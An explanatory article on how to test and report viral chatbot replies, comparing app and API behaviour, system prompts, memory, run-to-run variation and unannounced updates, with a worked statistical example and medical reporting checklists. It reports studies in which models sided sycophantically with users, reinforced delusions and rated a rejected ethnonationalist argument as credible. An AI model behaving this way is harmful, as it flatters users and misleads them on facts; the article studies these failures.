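The study in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) began with one odd chat. A user on X had asked Grok whether a story about extending a European student exchange programme to North Africa was true. Grok's answer mentioned "native interests", and in the follow-up it cited Frank Salter, whose ethnonationalist theories mainstream evolutionary biologists reject. The researchers wrote a short statement of Salter's argument and asked models from four companies to rate its scientific credibility from 0 to 100. For the apps, they used two accounts per model and started a new chat for every run.

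The researchers also included a well-established claim about evolution and a refuted one. Every model rated those two correctly, so a high score for Salter's argument is unlikely to have come from general ignorance of biology. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the argument about 75 over the API, while models from other companies gave it between 15 and 45. The original chat had therefore pointed to something real about that version of Grok. The study doesn't show why Grok cited Salter in that particular thread, because the researchers tested the argument without rerunning the conversation.

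### From the app to the API

Users can't remove the system prompt in the app, so testing its effect requires the API. Testers usually send the question first with an empty system prompt and then with the published one. If the reply appears with the empty prompt, it didn't depend on the app's instructions or its memory of the user. If it appears only with the published prompt, the tester can remove sections to find which lines cause the reply, or swap in prompts from different dates, as the New York Times did with Grok.

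If the reply appears in neither case, the result is harder to interpret because the app and the API differ in other ways. Several studies have measured the size of these differences.

In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and to the matching models over the API with an empty system prompt, three times each. With GPT-5.3, the app's replies averaged 377 words and the API's averaged 268. Emojis appeared in 37% of the app's replies and 1% of the API's. Invitations to continue the conversation appeared in 98% of the app's replies and 71% of the API's.

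The medical content differed much less. The researchers listed the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts in each reply, then measured what share of the combined list two replies had in common. An app reply and an API reply shared about 62%, while two replies from the same source shared about 65%. An API rerun would therefore be a fair guide to which illnesses GPT-5.3 mentions, but a poor guide to how chatty its replies are. With GPT-5.4, some of the differences reversed. API replies invited the user to continue more often than app replies did (99% against 67%), so a tester's findings about the gap for one model may not hold for the next.

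The app itself can also change with the question. Pu and colleagues later tried ChatGPT's health mode, which is meant to start when someone asks about their own health. It started for 42 of the 50 questions, and the other eight were all about another person. Changing "my cough" to "my son's cough" in a rerun could therefore also keep health mode from starting.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) separates the differences between ChatGPT and the API from random variation between runs. The researchers put 401 multiple-choice questions about bias and safety to logged-out ChatGPT and to the API, with three runs in each condition. On the bias questions with search off, two API runs disagreed 8.9% of the time, two app runs disagreed 10.0% of the time, and an app run and an API run disagreed 13.0% of the time. Most of the disagreement between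 app and API would have appeared between two runs of the same setup, so comparing one app reply with one API reply shows very little about the effect of the setup.

With search on, the app and the API had only about 4% of their cited web pages in common, so an API rerun is weak evidence about any reply that relied on a search. Refusals were also hard to repeat. The whole study had only six, on four questions, and three of those questions produced a refusal in only one run out of three. Someone who repeats the question from a genuine screenshot of a refusal may therefore get an answer a minute later. Encarnación and colleagues also conclude that a guardrail is useless if people can get around it by asking again, but six refusals are too few to support such a broad claim.

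Adding a leaked system prompt barely reduced the average gap, and it can widen the gap for some models. The table uses results from Wang and colleagues to show how often each model sided with the user in both versions of the personal conflict test, one of which reverses the roles.

| Model | API, empty prompt | API, circulated prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 12% | 32% |
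| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Fast) | 14% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32% | 44% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15% | 27% | 24% |

The prompt brought GPT-5.4 close to its behaviour in the app. It moved Gemini well past its app result, made almost no difference to Sonnet, and moved Opus and GPT-5.3 further from theirs. Someone who tested only Opus this way might have concluded that Anthropic's instructions make Claude less sycophantic in the app, although Opus was more sycophantic in the app than in tests with or without the prompt.

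### Why an empty API request isn't a blank control

Using the API with an empty prompt removes the app's tools, memory and unpublished instructions, so people often treat it as the model with nothing around it. This helps show what the model does without them, but it won't reproduce a reply that depends on one of them.

The company can also add its own text. The Future of Life Institute found prefixes in xAI's repository, so a developer who leaves the system prompt empty may still be sending Grok some of xAI's instructions.

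The model may also differ, and Wang and colleagues had no way to verify that it was the same. They could largely rule out an effect from the randomness settings, since changing them did not significantly affect accuracy in any of eight tests.

Even the route a request takes to the API can affect the results. Scarso and colleagues first tried OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, but stopped using it when some ratings differed by up to 10 points from those they got directly.

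The same model can give very different answers in the app and over the API. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast still rated Salter's argument at about 75 over the API. On the web, it gave the argument 0 in 13 of 15 runs, and 40 and 42 in the other two. The zeros came without any explanation, and one reply gave 40 and then added a 0, so the researchers suspect that something had broken. Two people who tested Grok in different places could have reported opposite conclusions, in good faith, about whether it endorses the theory.

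Claude Opus 4.1 had shown a different split between the web and the API in November 2025. It refused to rate the statement in all 15 web runs, on the grounds that a number would lend credibility to a loaded claim, but answered 25 in every API run. A screenshot of the refusal would have been genuine, but an API rerun would have seemed to disprove it.

### A worked test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the bakery user's memory note or the system prompt led the model to advise resigning. The results here are invented. The user supplies the wording of the note, and the company publishes the system prompt. The tester sends the question over the API 200 times: 50 with both the note and the prompt, 50 with only the note, 50 with only the prompt, and 50 with neither.

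Before the first run, the tester defines a striking reply as one that tells the user to resign without mentioning any risk, and asks someone else to score the replies without knowing which setup produced them. The tester sends each run as a separate request so that no reply can influence the next. The tester mixes runs of the four setups in random order on a single day, so that an update during the test would affect all of them.

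| Striking replies | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| With memory note | 30 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Without memory note | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

With the system prompt in place, the rate was 3 in 50 without the note and 30 in 50 with it. Chance affects both numbers, so the true rates could differ from these, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 16% without the note and 46% to 72% with it. If the note made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100 million tests, so the tester can safely conclude that the note matters.

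The effect of the system prompt is harder to judge. The difference between 30 and 28 could easily be chance, but it is also consistent with the prompt raising the rate by 20 points. The difference between 3 and 0 is no clearer, since a gap at least that large would appear in about a quarter of such tests even if the prompt had no effect.

If 50 runs produce no striking replies, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6%. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of getting no striking replies in 50 runs is (1 − *p*)^50. At a rate of 6%, this is 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. A shortcut for estimating the highest plausible rate is to divide 3 by the number of runs, which here gives 3/50, or 6%.

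Lower rates are compatible with the result. If the model gave reckless advice to 1% of people, about 61% of 50-run tests would still show none. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes about 300 runs with no striking replies. A reader who tries a viral question ten times and never gets the viral answer has ruled out only rates above about 26%.

All four setups are needed because the note and the system prompt might each be enough to produce the advice. If so, the advice would become less frequent only when both were removed.

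This test is still a reconstruction, and it leaves out the five web pages the app found for the bakery user. Adding them as a third factor would double the runs to 400. The tester could also repeat the left-hand column in the app itself, with 50 personalized and 50 unpersonalized temporary chats. That would use the real system prompt, but it would switch off custom instructions and plugins along with memory. It would also be slow. Wang and colleagues automated their browsers and limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. They warn that the apps' terms of service may restrict such automation.

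### When the reply doesn't come back

A failed rerun can mean that the original reply was rare, that it depended on hidden context, that someone faked it, or that the company has since changed the product. Companies change their products often enough to make many failed reruns ambiguous.

Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in early October 2025 and compared their results with the SpiralBench team's results from mid-August. Both teams used the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name. In August, harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing delusions, scored about ten times as high as helpful ones, such as pushing back. In October, the helpful behaviours scored higher by a similar margin. A difference in method between the teams is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two tests. Someone who reran an August transcript in October could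 have wrongly dismissed it as a fluke.

Grok changed even faster. Around the end of October 2025, Grok 4 on the web rated Salter's argument anywhere from 10 to 92, but within two weeks its ratings were between 70 and 75. The API average was 24.8 both times, so rerunning the test through the API would not have revealed the change. Scarso and colleagues attribute it to an unannounced update, and note that Musk had reposted a claim about new system prompts on 7 November. An unannounced switch to another model could also explain it, because Grok 4 Fast rated the argument at exactly 70 in all 20 API runs later that month.

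Sometimes the model is no longer available. Pu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT in April 2026, but by August they could no longer select it there.

A successful rerun is usually more informative than a failed one. If the reply appears again in an unpersonalized chat with search off, the product can produce it without the sharer's history, even if other things have changed since the original chat. A failed rerun is much more informative if the sharer's original setup still produces the reply on the same day. If that setup no longer produces it either, a failure with memory removed doesn't show whether the reply depended on memory. Saving the answers to a few ordinary questions at the time of the original chat also helps. If those answers have changed as well, the product has probably changed.

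### Unwritten habits and medical checklists

People who study models by talking to them mostly follow unwritten conventions, such as starting a new chat without custom instructions, posting a link to the full conversation, and repeating the test on a second account. Others often try the same prompt within hours, before the company has had time to change anything. But testers seldom report how many attempts they made or decide beforehand what would count as a failure.

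Medical researchers have written rules for reporting studies of chatbots that give health advice, because patients may act on what a chatbot tells them. One set is CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool. Its developers reviewed earlier research, surveyed 531 people from several countries and held meetings of a 48-member panel (Huo, 2025). *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025) describes the tool's 12 items with 39 subitems. They cover the model's identity, the prompts, how researchers asked the questions, the sample size and where readers can find the data.

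MI-CLEAR-LLM is a shorter checklist for studies of how accurate language models are in healthcare. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) updated it. The checklist covers which model the researchers used, how they dealt with randomness, the exact prompts, including punctuation and spaces, and whether each question had its own session.

Published studies often fall short of these standards. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* reviewed 246 papers in radiology. All named the model, but only 28% gave its version, 36% the date of access and 41% the full prompts. Many of these papers therefore leave out details that a sceptical reader should ask for when shown a screenshot.

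The checklists also can't recover what the researchers never saw. Someone who tests ChatGPT in a browser can report everything they typed without knowing what the app added. Some medical papers deal with this by limiting their claims. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, which followed CHART, presents its findings as outputs of public interfaces during a set period and warns against reading them as permanent rankings of "hidden backend model weights". Most viral posts would be more accurate with the same limit, for example if they said "ChatGPT told me this on Tuesday with memory on" instead of "ChatGPT believes this", which the sharer usually can't support.

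### What a sharer should disclose

A full medical checklist would be too much to ask of someone posting a strange reply. A few lines would answer most of a reader's questions:

- a link to the whole chat, and whether the sharer edited a message or regenerated a reply
- the app, the subscription plan, the model name on the screen, and the date and time
- any custom instructions, chosen personality, project or custom version of the chatbot
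- whether memory, search and connected accounts were on
- the number of attempts, and how many gave a similar reply
- what happened when the sharer asked again in an unpersonalized temporary chat

Disclosing memory reduces the user's privacy. Memory can include details about their health, family and finances, and the entries that best explain a reply may be the most sensitive ones. The bakery user would have to tell the public, and perhaps their manager at the hospital, that they had twice put off leaving and regretted it.

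Publishing only the relevant memory entries is a poor compromise. The sharer would have to guess which entries mattered, and even memories from an unrelated part of their life can distort an answer. Readers could not tell what the sharer had left out.

The last item on the list avoids most of this problem. If the unpersonalized chats give the same advice, readers learn that the reply didn't depend on the memory, and the sharer hasn't revealed any of it. If the advice disappears, the sharer can write that it seems to depend on their settings or history, without describing either. Readers still have to trust the sharer's report of the result, though anyone can run the unpersonalized half of the test. Sharers have good reason to keep the contents of memory private, but they should still say whether memory was on.
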